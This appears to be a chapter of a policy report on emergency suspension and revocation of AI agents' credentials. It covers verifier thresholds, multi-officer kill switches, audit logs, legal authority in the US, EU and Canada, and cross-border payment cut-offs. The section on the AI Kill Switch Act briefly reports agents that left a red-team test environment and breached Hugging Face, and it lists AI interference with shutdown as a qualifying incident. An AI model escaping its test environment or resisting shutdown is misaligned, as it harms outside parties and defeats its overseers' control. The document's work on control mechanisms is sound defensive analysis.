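A verifier should fail closed when p > C / (C + H), where p is the chance that a request comes from a revoked agent, C is the harm from refusing a legitimate request, and H is the harm from accepting a request from a revoked agent. This is the same formula used to decide when to suspend an agent.

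Suppose refusing to show an agent a calendar costs 1 cent, and showing it to a revoked agent does $1 of harm. The threshold is then about 1%. For a money transfer, a delay might cost 10 cents and a wrongful payment $500, so the threshold is 0.02%. If one request in 1,000 (0.1%) comes from a revoked agent, the calendar should fail open and the transfer should fail closed. A government minister's calendar might need to fail closed too, because showing it to a revoked agent would do much more harm.

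Treating the two differently also prevents most of the disruption. If one act in 1,000 is a purchase and only purchases fail closed, a 15-minute outage would block 150,000 acts by the platform's agents instead of 150 million.

An attacker who can cause the outage can make p far higher than it is on a normal day, so failing open needs limits:

| Action | What a verifier could do when it cannot check the credential |
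|---|---|
| Read an ordinary calendar | Accept the agent's credential for up to an hour |
| Send an email | Hold the message until the check works again |
| Buy something for up to $20 | Accept one purchase per agent, if a shared record can enforce the limit |
| Transfer money or delete a database | Refuse |
| Reorder hospital supplies | Ask a person to approve the order |

If 300,000 faulty agents each made one $20 purchase, the loss would be at most $6 million.

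A system that fails closed wrongly refuses fewer requests when heartbeats are delivered more reliably. In Deochake's simulation of lost heartbeats, sending each one by two routes cut wrongful refusals from 0.15% of requests to 0.01%. This improvement depends on the two routes failing independently. With a single route, making heartbeats valid for 10 seconds instead of 30 raised wrongful refusals to 1.11%.

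### Dividing the switch among five officers

A platform can prevent one person from misusing the switch by requiring several officers to approve each order. With a threshold signature, each officer holds a share of the signing key, and nobody ever holds the whole key. Any three shares, for example, can produce a valid signature.

Suppose there are n officers and an order needs k of them. If each is reachable with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that at least k are reachable is:

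P(k) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i officers from n. Replacing a with the probability that an attacker controls each officer's share gives the chance that the attacker could issue an order. The table uses five officers, each reachable with probability 0.8 and compromised with probability 0.02.

| Officers required | Chance that enough are reachable | Chance that an attacker controls enough |
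|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.00008% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.0000003% |

Requiring three officers instead of one makes misuse about 1,200 times less likely, but about one order in 17 would fail because too few officers could be reached. A paid on-call rota could fix this. If it made each officer reachable 95% of the time, at least three would be available 99.9% of the time. Adding two officers instead, while still requiring three, would raise availability to 99.5% but increase the risk of misuse to 0.026%.

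### When the officers fail together

These figures assume that the officers' problems are unrelated. But one phone network outage could make all five unreachable, and one flaw in their signing devices could expose every share.

Suppose each officer is still unreachable 20% of the time and has a 2% chance of being compromised, but half of each figure comes from events that affect all five officers at once.

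| Officers required | Available: independent | Available: half shared | Misuse: independent | Misuse: half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 90.0% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 0.008% | 1.0% |

A shared flaw makes misuse about 130 times more likely when three officers are required. Requiring all five would barely help, because the flaw exposes all their shares together. When one officer is enough, the shared flaw lowers the risk, because compromises tend to happen together instead of on separate occasions.

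Shared causes of failure can be hard to see. During Cloudflare's outage, customers could not log in to its control panel with a password, a Google account or their company's login system. Each method failed for a different immediate reason, but all three depended at least partly on the same data store. Programs that logged in with certificates or fixed service tokens were unaffected. The officers should likewise be able to sign an order on their own devices without first logging in to a central service. They should also use different makes of device and different phone networks, and at least one officer should work for another organisation.

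### Short suspensions that end automatically

Suspension can require fewer officers than revocation because it is easier to reverse. For example, two of the five officers could suspend a platform's agents for up to four hours, while extending the suspension or revoking the credentials would take three. On the original assumptions, at least two officers are reachable 99.3% of the time. An attacker would have a 0.38% chance of being able to order a suspension, but it would end after four hours unless a third officer agreed to extend it.

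The platform also has to prevent an attacker from ordering one suspension after another. A second suspension of the same agents within a day should therefore require three officers.

If suspensions lapse automatically, someone who controls the faulty agents could try to keep the officers from meeting the deadline. So when a suspension lapses without a decision, the agents should regain only read access, and spending should resume only after three officers approve it. Revocation should not lapse, because a stolen credential is just as dangerous after four hours.

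A deadline would also have made the companies that blocked WikiLeaks decide repeatedly whether to continue the block. They could have renewed it each time, so a deadline works better if each renewal requires a published reason and approval from someone outside the company.

### Logs that outsiders can check

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion. Its security team had written an alert that used a log of mailbox access, which Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. British victims did not have the extra logs, which made it harder for the UK's cyber security agency to check what Microsoft told it. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of logging at no extra charge.

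An agent platform needs one log of the credentials it issues and another of its orders to suspend or revoke them. The issuance log could store a fingerprint of each credential. If a verifier receives a credential with a valid signature but no entry in that log, either someone forged the credential or the log is incomplete. Such a log could have exposed the tokens Storm-0558 forged, because Microsoft's login system had never issued them.

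The log of orders should record each order's time, the number of agents affected, the type of reason, the officers' roles and the time of the next review. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who keeps a copy can detect a later change or deletion.

Publishing every detail of a revocation order immediately could help an attacker. The platform can publish a cryptographic hash of the order right away and the full text once the danger has passed. Readers can then check the text against the hash to confirm that nobody changed the order in between.

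A public log can't stop abuse unless someone has the power to review a revocation order and end it. The WikiLeaks block was public knowledge, yet it continued for more than two years.

### Releasing orders in stages

After its outage, Google promised to spread policy data gradually, even data meant to reach every region almost at once. Cloudflare reached a similar conclusion after its own outage, which *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces to a change in database permissions. Cloudflare has since finished a programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", that included safer ways to release such changes.

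Releasing a revocation order gradually gives faulty agents more time to act. Suppose an order against 300,000 faulty agents, each acting once a minute, reaches verifiers that handle 1% of requests at first, 10% after one minute, and 100% after two. The agents could then complete about 567,000 more acts than if every verifier had received the order immediately.

Suppose the order contains an error that crashes every verifier it reaches, and engineers need 40 minutes to fix it. If the order went to all verifiers at once, the platform's agents would lose 400 million acts. If it went out in stages and the engineers noticed the crash during the first stage, the agents would lose about 4 million. If an unwanted act is as harmful as a refused one, the staged release is worthwhile when the chance of such an error is above 0.14%. If an unwanted act is 100 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 12.5%.

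An urgent order in a familiar format should usually go to everyone at once. The platform should release any change to the format, or to the software that reads it, in stages before an urgent order depends on it. It should then send a harmless test order that uses every field, because Google's gradual release missed a fault in code that had not yet run. A verifier that receives an order it cannot read should keep its last valid status list and raise an alarm instead of crashing.

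### Separate operators for issuing and revoking

If one company runs both the issuing and the revoking service, an intruder may be able to create credentials and also stop anyone from cancelling them. If separate companies run them, a thief with the issuing key still can't undo a revocation, and a thief with the revocation key can stop agents but can't create one that spends money.

The revocation operator can also keep a list of valid credentials, with a fingerprint of each. Verifiers would refuse any credential not on the list, even if its signature is genuine. A thief would then also have to get a forged credential onto the list, and the operator could make that harder by refusing any addition that lacks a matching record of the principal's consent.

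Using separate operators adds another service that can fail. If each operator is available 99.9% of the time and a verifier needs both, both are available about 99.8% of the time, which adds nearly nine hours of downtime a year. Verifiers that store a recent status list can keep working through most short outages.

The independent operator could also abuse its power, so the platform needs a way to challenge the operator's orders and, if necessary, switch to another operator. The two companies should not share an owner, a cloud provider or the staff who hold the keys, because one intrusion or outage could then affect both.

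## Legal authority and safeguards when a state orders revocation

A platform's contracts give its officers the authority to suspend or revoke agents' credentials. A government that wants to stop the same agents needs a law that lets it give orders to whoever controls the credentials. It can act through a regulator with standing powers or by emergency decree.

### Contract, regulatory order and decree

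A company can revoke a credential on whatever evidence its contract allows. In the contracts that Blycha and colleagues propose, the triggers include a breach, the principal's instruction, an unauthorised update to the agent and a decision by an authority that can bind the parties. Revocation takes effect only after any notice period or time allowed for fixing a breach has ended. This would be too slow in an emergency, so the contract should allow immediate suspension and require notice only before permanent revocation.

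To order revocation, a regulator needs evidence of a violation or danger that its statute describes. It usually has to hear the company first, but many statutes let it act sooner in urgent cases. An emergency decree requires a finding that an emergency exists, and it can bind many companies at once, usually without warning the people it affects.

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds the government but not private companies, so officials may be tempted to ask a company to revoke an agent's access under its contract instead of issuing an order themselves. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site, and both did so within days. A federal appeals court found that the pressure probably violated the site's freedom of speech and ordered an injunction. An agent platform should log every government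 request to suspend agents, so that a court can later determine whether a suspension was the company's decision or the state's.

### Powers in the United States

The main U.S. emergency economic power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The government can then block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest.

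If a foreign hacking group took over the platform with 10 million agents, the Treasury could block the group's money and forbid American companies to serve it. But the agents' payment tokens mostly belong to American principals, and the Act does not clearly cover those tokens. The Act does not apply to a faulty model update with no foreign connection.

No court has settled whether an agent's credential counts as property under the Act. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not block certain programs of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency, because nobody could own or control them. Most agent credentials differ from those programs because their issuers can cancel them.

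Bank regulators can issue a bank a temporary order that takes effect on delivery. They could use one to make a card issuer decline a platform's payments, but only if the payments seriously endangered the bank or its depositors, and they would need a separate order for each bank. The card networks are best placed to block a whole platform. Regulators examine these networks as suppliers to banks, which gives them influence over the networks but no settled power to order such a block.

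### Powers in the European Union

Under the Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank can block a payment instrument if its contract with the customer allows this and it suspects fraud or a security problem. An agent's payment token probably qualifies as a payment instrument. The bank must tell the customer why it blocked the instrument, and must unblock or replace it once the reason no longer applies. This power belongs to the bank rather than the state, but it suits an early response because the bank can act on suspicion alone.

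Under the AI Act, a national authority can make a company correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. An agent that buys the wrong item would rarely meet that test. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse.

A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. But the order goes to the company that supplies the system or model, not to the issuers of its agents' credentials. Those credentials keep working if the agents switch to another model.

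| Power | Who can use it | Notice and hearing | Agent credentials it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency economic powers | The president, usually through the Treasury | The owner can petition after the block, and the Treasury has no fixed deadline to decide | Payment tokens and accounts in which a foreign person has an interest |
| US temporary banking order | The bank's regulator | The bank has 10 days to ask a court to lift the order | Payment tokens on that bank's cards |
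| EU rule on blocking payment instruments | The bank or other payment company | The customer gets notice beforehand if possible, and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security | Payment tokens of the company's own customers |
| EU AI Act | A national authority for systems, the Commission for general-purpose models | The company has at least 10 working days to respond, or a hearing afterwards if the matter is urgent | None directly |

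None of these powers clearly lets an authority order all the issuers to suspend one platform's access tokens, payment tokens and mandates together.

### Bills on shutdown orders and agent access

No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to explicitly authorize the state to order an issuer to revoke agent credentials. Two US bills from 2026 come closest.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut a system down. The company would have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would then verify. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was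 still in committee at the end of November.

The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A platform that charged 10 million users $4 a month would earn $480 million a year and would not be covered. The bill does not mention access tokens, payment tokens or mandates, so an order to a model's developer would not oblige a card network to suspend anything.

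An order would require a finding that an incident has already occurred. Qualifying incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown, and pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary could not act on a 3.8% probability of a real fault, although the earlier calculation favoured suspending a platform at that probability.

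The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI could argue that the breach therefore falls outside the definition. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Congress could remove the doubt by covering any test that affects outsiders.

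The Stop Rogue AI Act deals more directly with agents' access. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for finding agents on a network, verifying who operates them and revoking their access at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer. These standards would help organisations control agents on their own systems, but would not let the state order revocation. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they would be voluntary for most organisations, and that NIST would have a year to write them. A third bill, from Senator Mark Warner, would set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

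### Whether the hearing can come afterwards

American courts usually decide how much process the government owes someone with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments without first holding an oral hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

- the importance of what the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far another safeguard would reduce it
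- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard

In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge, whose disability benefits had been stopped without a prior evidentiary hearing. He had been able to respond in writing and could get a full hearing later, with back payments if he won.

For most principals, losing an agent for a day matters less than losing a disability payment. The risk of a mistake may be high, because model labels can be wrong and a platform-wide order stops many harmless agents. But a hearing in the first hour would seldom correct these mistakes, because investigators would not yet know the cause of the fault, and waiting would let the fault continue. The test therefore favours suspending first, provided a hearing follows soon.

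The Supreme Court has required a prompt hearing after a suspension imposed without one. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), it allowed New York to suspend a racehorse trainer before a hearing because a horse had failed a drug test, but held that the state violated due process by not guaranteeing a prompt hearing afterwards. In 1988 the court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank official, but a grand jury had already found grounds to charge the official with a crime. A state that orders revocation because it suspects a software fault has no such independent finding to support its decision.

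The cost of a wrong suspension shows how prompt the review should be. Suppose the earlier figures, $50 million for a real fault and $2 million for a needless stop, are daily costs, the chance that the fault is real is 20%, and a hearing takes one day. Holding the hearing first has an expected cost of 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million. Suspending first has an expected cost of 0.8 × $2 million, or $1.6 million, for each day until the review. Suspending first is therefore cheaper only if the review finishes in less than 6.25 days.

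Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to petition against an order, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. The order would remain in force during that time, and if the Secretary did not respond, the petition would count as refused. A company that used its full 48 hours could wait seven days from the order for an answer from the same official who issued it. It could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for that court. Principals would have no right to petition.

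European law reaches a similar result through the duty to give reasons. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as an associate of al-Qaeda. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a warning would have let Kadi move the money. But it held that the EU should have given its reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, so that Kadi could challenge them in court. The court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi, but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. In a second judgment in 2013, the court held that the authorities must have evidence for at least one reason sufficient to justify the freeze.

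If an agent platform were warned of an order, an attacker inside it could evade the order by issuing new credentials. This justifies keeping the order secret, but only until the suspension takes effect. The platform should then get the reasons for the order immediately, and principals should get enough of them to contest a mistake.

### Canada's account freezes

In early 2022, people blocked central Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks to protest against COVID-19 restrictions and the government. Others blocked border crossings. On February 14, the Canadian government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time.

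The next day, the Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) required banks, insurers, crowdfunding sites and payment companies to stop serving any "designated person", defined as anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in the prohibited protest activity. The order listed no names. Each company had to keep checking whether it held such a person's property and report what it found to the police or the intelligence service.

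In practice, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) supplied most of the names. According to the RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022), the people named were influential figures in the Ottawa protest and vehicle owners or drivers who refused to leave. The RCMP did not provide a list of donors. The banks compared the names with their own records and also froze some accounts based on their own assessment.

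The Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2022) records police testimony that the RCMP passed on information about 57 people and organisations, and that companies froze at least 257 accounts. In the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's *Evidence* (2022), a finance official put the total at about 280 accounts, credit cards and credit lines, holding about 8 million Canadian dollars. Banks began lifting the freezes on February 21. The government revoked the order on February 23, and the last of these freezes ended by the next day.

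The order was hard to apply even on this small scale. The bankers' association told the Standing Committee on Finance that banks saw the final text when the public did, and then relied on spoken guidance. A freeze on a joint account cut off the other holder too. The order made no exception for rent or child support, and officials were still considering one when the order ended.

Nobody was clearly responsible for correcting mistakes. The bankers' association advised customers to contact their bank and then the RCMP, while the RCMP sent people back to their bank. The association knew of no account that a bank had frozen in error, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because there was no proper complaints process.

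The RCMP telephoned a number of people before giving their names to the banks, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. That gave some protesters a chance to leave and keep their accounts. Officials could not telephone the principals of 300,000 faulty agents, so they would have to send notice through the agents' apps.

### What the Canadian courts held

A mandatory public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal standard for using the Emergencies Act, but the Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, finding that there had been no national emergency (The Canadian Press, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026).

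The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the 2024 ruling on January 16, 2026. According to its summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that ordinary laws could not deal with the protests. The judges also found that the economic order violated the right against unreasonable searches because it required companies to disclose, without a warrant or a specific procedure, property they had "reason to believe" belonged to a designated person.

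JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) reports that the court's finding of unreasonable searches covers both the account-freezing framework and the sharing of information. However, the court's own summary identifies only the two sections on disclosure as authorising unreasonable searches. The judgment is therefore stronger authority against vague duties to search and report than against short freezes in general.

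The law may still change, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22, 2026 to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). In the Attorney General of Canada's *Memorandum of Argument* (2026), the government asks the court to decide how judges should review an emergency declaration, and whether the measures on assemblies and accounts unjustifiably limited constitutional rights. The government argues that the lower courts judged officials with hindsight instead of asking whether they acted reasonably on what they knew at the time.

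The first judgment came 23 months after an order that lasted eight days. Courts elsewhere may offer even less protection. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) points out that common law judges have usually deferred to governments that declare emergencies. Whatever the Supreme Court decides, an order should therefore contain safeguards that work without a lawsuit.

### What an order should contain

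The next table compares the Canadian measures with the American bill.

| Safeguard | Canada's measures in 2022 | AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Named target | People defined by their conduct | One company's system, or accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary identifies |
| Suspension first | Banks froze property but did not confiscate it | The action must be proportionate, but can be a shutdown |
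| Time limit | The emergency declaration would have expired after 30 days | None |
| Prompt review | No procedure for account holders in the order | Up to five days after a petition, for the company only |
| Essential uses | An exception for some insurance policies | The department must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules |
| Compensation | The Emergencies Act provides for it | None |
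| Published record | The order was public, but not how widely banks were applying it | A report to Congress, with no deadline |

An order for agents could read:

> Suspend all payment tokens issued to token requestor 4471, and all access tokens labelled with model version 6.2. Exempt each agent on the essential-use register for up to $200 of purchases a day. This order takes effect at 14:00 UTC on March 3 and ends at 14:00 UTC on March 6 unless a judge extends it. The platform and any affected principal may ask for a review.

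The identifiers matter most because a verifier's software can match a token requestor ID but cannot determine whether an agent is "indirectly" engaged in something unlawful. The order should go to issuers and card networks as well as the platform, in case an attacker controls the platform. The authority should also decide which agents are covered. A bankers' representative made the same comparison with sanctions in testimony published on openparliament.ca, saying that sanctions normally state their exemptions and that the government is responsible for who is on the list and who comes off it.

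More severe orders should require stronger evidence. Reasonable suspicion could justify a three-day suspension, but extending it should require proof that the fault probably exists. Permanent revocation should require a separate order, unless someone may have copied the credential. If the probability of a fault is 4%, a state should usually leave the decision to the platform, which can suspend under its contract and answer to its customers.

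Three days is well within the 6.25-day limit calculated above. Someone independent of the official who gave the order should hold one early hearing on the fault itself, because 10 million separate hearings would be impossible. Principals could use a short form to show that their agent is not in the named class. If the judge does not extend the order, the state's power ends, but the platform can continue its own suspension.

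Essential uses need an exemption because revocation could stop an agent that is ordering medicine. If 1% of the platform's agents are exempt and 3% of those are faulty, the $200 daily limit per agent caps the loss at $600,000 a day. The platform can build the register of exempt agents from the records it keeps for restoring the most urgent agents first.

Issuers will hesitate to obey revocation orders unless the law protects them when they do. Canada gave companies immunity, and its Emergencies Act made the government responsible for compensation. The same arrangement would suit orders to revoke agents' credentials. If the state paid the full daily loss of 20 cents for each wrongly stopped agent, a mistaken three-day order against the whole platform would cost it about $6 million. The platform could credit those small sums automatically, and principals with larger losses could file claims.

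A court once briefly barred DigiCert from revoking certificates, so the law should also settle what happens when a court forbids a revocation that the state has ordered. Publishing the order should count as notice to merchants, as with a withdrawn mandate.

The published record should include the legal basis, the exemptions used and the result of the review, in addition to what the platform's own log of orders contains. During the Canadian freezes, legislators had to decide whether to support the emergency powers without knowing how many accounts banks would freeze. One member of the finance committee blamed some of the misinformation about the freezes on this lack of transparency.

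### The cost in speed

Requiring a legal order can allow a fault to spread while lawyers prepare the order. If a judge had to approve it first and took 30 minutes, the 300,000 faulty agents in the earlier example would complete 9 million more acts.

Most of these safeguards, however, apply after the suspension takes effect. Beforehand, the official only has to identify the agents, check the exemptions and record the reasons. With a prepared form and an up-to-date register, this might delay the suspension by two minutes, during which the faulty agents would carry out 600,000 unwanted acts. A mistaken platform-wide order that takes an hour to correct would block 600 million legitimate acts. If an unwanted act is as harmful as a blocked legitimate one, the delay is worthwhile when the checks prevent such a mistake in more than one order in 1,000. If an unwanted act is 100 times as harmful, the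 threshold rises to one order in 10.

Precise orders can also be faster to carry out. Canadian banks had to ask the government what the order meant before they could apply it with confidence, whereas software can apply a list of identifiers immediately.

Officials who expect a court to overrule them may wait too long to act. The Canadian government argues that the lower courts' approach would hamper its response to future crises. Reviewers should therefore judge the first three days of a suspension by what officials knew when they ordered it, and any extension by what investigators have learned since. Officials could then act early on incomplete evidence, but would need more evidence to keep the agents suspended.

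## Revocation across borders

A state can usually enforce a revocation order only against companies that have offices, staff or money there. An agent's purchase may involve companies in five countries, so an order that binds one company may not bind the others. An order to a global company can also stop payments in countries whose governments object to the order.

### Who can cut which link

Suppose a user in France has an agent run by an American platform. The user's card comes from a bank in Lithuania and runs on an American network. The agent is buying a camera lens from a shop in Japan.

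| Party | Who can compel it most directly | What stops if it obeys | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | France | The mandates this user withdraws | Other users' agents |
| Agent platform | The United States | Everything its agents do through its computers | Use of any credential that someone has copied |
| Card issuer | Lithuania and the EU | Payments with this bank's cards and tokens, in any country | Payments with other banks' cards |
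| Card network | The United States, and European authorities for its European subsidiaries | All payments that pass through the network | Payments that a domestic system processes |
| Merchant and its bank | Japan | Sales at this shop, or at every shop the bank serves | The agent's purchases elsewhere |

A card payment needs the card issuer, the network and the merchant's bank, so the United States, Lithuania or Japan could each stop this sale alone. Stopping the agent from paying at all is harder, because it can switch to another means of payment if it has one.

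Courts sometimes order companies to act outside the court's own country. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that required Google to remove certain websites from its search results worldwide. A US court then blocked enforcement of that order in the United States. A national order to revoke tokens worldwide could be blocked by foreign courts in the same way.

### Visa and Mastercard leave Russia

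The largest test of a card network's reach came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Mastercard (2022) first blocked several financial institutions because regulators required it. On March 5 it decided to suspend all its services in Russia, and Visa (2022) announced the same decision that day. Visa's Russian subsidiary set its cut-off for just after midnight on March 10, according to Interfax (2022). The delay of about four days doesn't show how fast the networks could have acted, since they had planned an orderly withdrawal.

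| Payment | After March 10 |
|---|---|
| Russian-issued Visa or Mastercard at a Russian shop | Worked |
| The same card abroad or at a foreign online shop | Failed |
| Foreign-issued card in Russia | Failed |
| Apple Pay or Google Pay in Russia | Unavailable |

Visa and Mastercard cards still worked inside Russia in 2022, after both companies had left, because Russia's National Payment Card System processed domestic payments. The system dates from 2014, when Western sanctions over Crimea left hundreds of thousands of people with useless cards, according to PYMNTS's *Russia’s Payments System Gets Around Mastercard, Visa Departure*. At the time, Visa and Mastercard handled almost all Russian card payments. A new law effectively forced them to hand over domestic processing, which moved to the Russian system in 2015. The system also launched its own card brand, Mir, but most Russians kept their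 Visa and Mastercard cards.

Mastercard clarified a day later that it would be unable to block domestic payments after the suspension, because they all ran over a switch operated by the central bank. A network's revocation order therefore affects only the payments that pass through its own systems.

Payment tokens are more exposed to a foreign cut-off than cards are. A domestic system can process a card number, but if the token vault is abroad, no one in the country can convert a token back into that number. This may be one reason phone wallets stopped working in Russia, as the Bank of Russia announced in *All payment cards issued by Russian banks continue to operate as normal* (2022), although Apple and Google had also restricted their services there. A country that wants agent payments to survive a foreign cut-off would need its own token vault.

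The central bank said the cards would work until they expired, but Russian banks have let customers use many of them for longer, which shows that an expiry date stops a credential only if the verifier enforces it.

Foreign pressure can still reach a domestic system indirectly. The Bank of Russia's *Visa and MasterCard payment cards continue to operate as normal in Russia* listed Turkey among nine countries and territories that accepted Mir cards. In September 2022 the US Treasury warned that foreign banks risked sanctions if they helped expand Mir's use, and several Turkish banks stopped accepting it within days.

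### National payment systems and their plans for agents

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money directly between bank accounts. *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026) reports that it handled 24.51 billion payments in August 2026, or about 9,150 a second. The National Payments Corporation of India operates UPI and answers to the Reserve Bank of India. A foreign government would have to ask Indian authorities to stop a UPI payment.

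Two apps with American owners, PhonePe and Google Pay, started roughly four-fifths of UPI payments in 2025. A US order to those owners could stop many people from paying even while UPI itself kept running. Such an order could also target American agent platforms. In October 2025, NPCI, OpenAI and the Indian payment company Razorpay announced a pilot of UPI purchases through ChatGPT.

NPCI had planned to launch a national standard, the Unified Agentic Protocol, on September 10, 2026, to register and verify agents and set limits on their authority. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that NPCI postponed the launch because it still needed the Reserve Bank's clearance. One concern was who would be liable when an agent goes wrong. NPCI is also developing a protocol for RuPay, India's domestic card network. The Indian company Pine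 Labs already offers a service that lets agents make UPI payments after a single approval.

*India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) describes two existing features that the national protocol would build on. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else, and Reserve Pay sets money aside for several later payments. Banks currently limit a Reserve Pay block to about $105 for up to 90 days, though NPCI may change both limits for agents. An account holder can already remove a delegate from UPI Circle, but it is not yet clear whether removing an agent would also release the money set aside for it. At the current limit, an agent that nobody could stop would cost its user at most about $105 per block, but ten million such blocks would put about $1.05 billion at risk.

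Elsewhere, users can withdraw some standing permissions through tools that were not designed for agents. In June 2025, Brazil's central bank added Pix Automático to Pix, its instant payment system, letting users approve recurring payments once and cancel the approval later. European law lets a payer withdraw consent to a series of payments, and any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised. This rule covers agents that pay by bank transfer, including through Wero, a payment service owned by European banks and payment companies. In China, Alipay introduced AI Pay in 2025 to let users pay for orders placed through an AI assistant.

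| System | Who runs it | How a foreign order might still have an effect | How a user can withdraw authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPI | NPCI, under India's central bank | Through foreign-owned apps and agent platforms | Remove the delegate in UPI Circle; the procedure for the new agent protocol is not yet clear |
| Pix | Brazil's central bank | Through Brazilian banks that do business in dollars | Cancel the recurring approval in the bank's app |
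| Alipay | Ant Group, under Chinese regulators | Through its partners abroad | Cancel an automatic payment in the app |
| Wero | A company owned by European banks and payment companies | Through owners that do business in the United States | Withdraw consent through the bank |

### The sanctioned judges in The Hague

On August 20, 2025, the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Guillou's bank cancelled his Visa card because the network is American, according to Justice Info's *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*. He also lost a hotel reservation in France within hours of booking it through Expedia, an American company. Corlin (2026) reports in *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare* that 11 of the court's judges were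 under sanctions by February 2026.

The sanctions forbid Americans and American companies to provide services to the judges or receive services from them. That ban alone has a wide effect in Europe, where international systems handled two-thirds of the euro area's card transactions in early 2024, according to European Central Bank findings cited in Agence Europe's *Sanctioned by US, ICC judge Nicolas Guillou warns of Europe’s banking*. Thoughts of European's *Why Europe Needs the Digital Euro* (2026) reports that the central bank also found that 13 of the 20 countries then in the euro area had no national card scheme.

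Some companies outside the United States went further than American law required. Banks refused transfers from sanctioned judges, and Guillou lost some accounts at non-American banks, according to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*. These banks had reason to be cautious because the United States can also sanction foreign companies that help a sanctioned person.

If Guillou used an American shopping agent, one US order could cut off access to the platform, the payment token and the card network at once, even if the user, bank and shop were all in France. An emergency revocation system would make such an order faster to carry out.

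On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself and gave American companies six months to end their dealings with it (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*).

### Europe's unused shield

The EU's main legal defence is the Blocking Statute of 1996, which forbids people and companies in the EU from complying with the foreign sanctions listed in its annex. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025) explains that the EU would first have to add the American order on the ICC to the annex. The Dutch foreign minister has called the statute the "nuclear option". On December 4, 2026, the European Commission still would not say whether it would use the statute, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. One of the temporary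 US exemptions for dealings with the court ends on April 7, 2027.

Using the statute may not restore anyone's card. TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps* argues that the EU cannot make its companies value European law above access to American markets. Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 for breaking the statute, whereas the French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay the United States almost $9 billion for violating its sanctions. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving a reason, but if the customer shows evidence that the company was obeying the sanctions, the company must prove otherwise.

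Amnesty International's *EU* (2026) proposes giving the court an account at the European Central Bank and serving its staff through publicly owned banks with little American business. These measures could allow salaries to be paid, but a judge would still need a card or an app that shops accept. Guillou favours a digital euro, central bank money for everyday payments, but the central bank does not expect to issue it before 2029.

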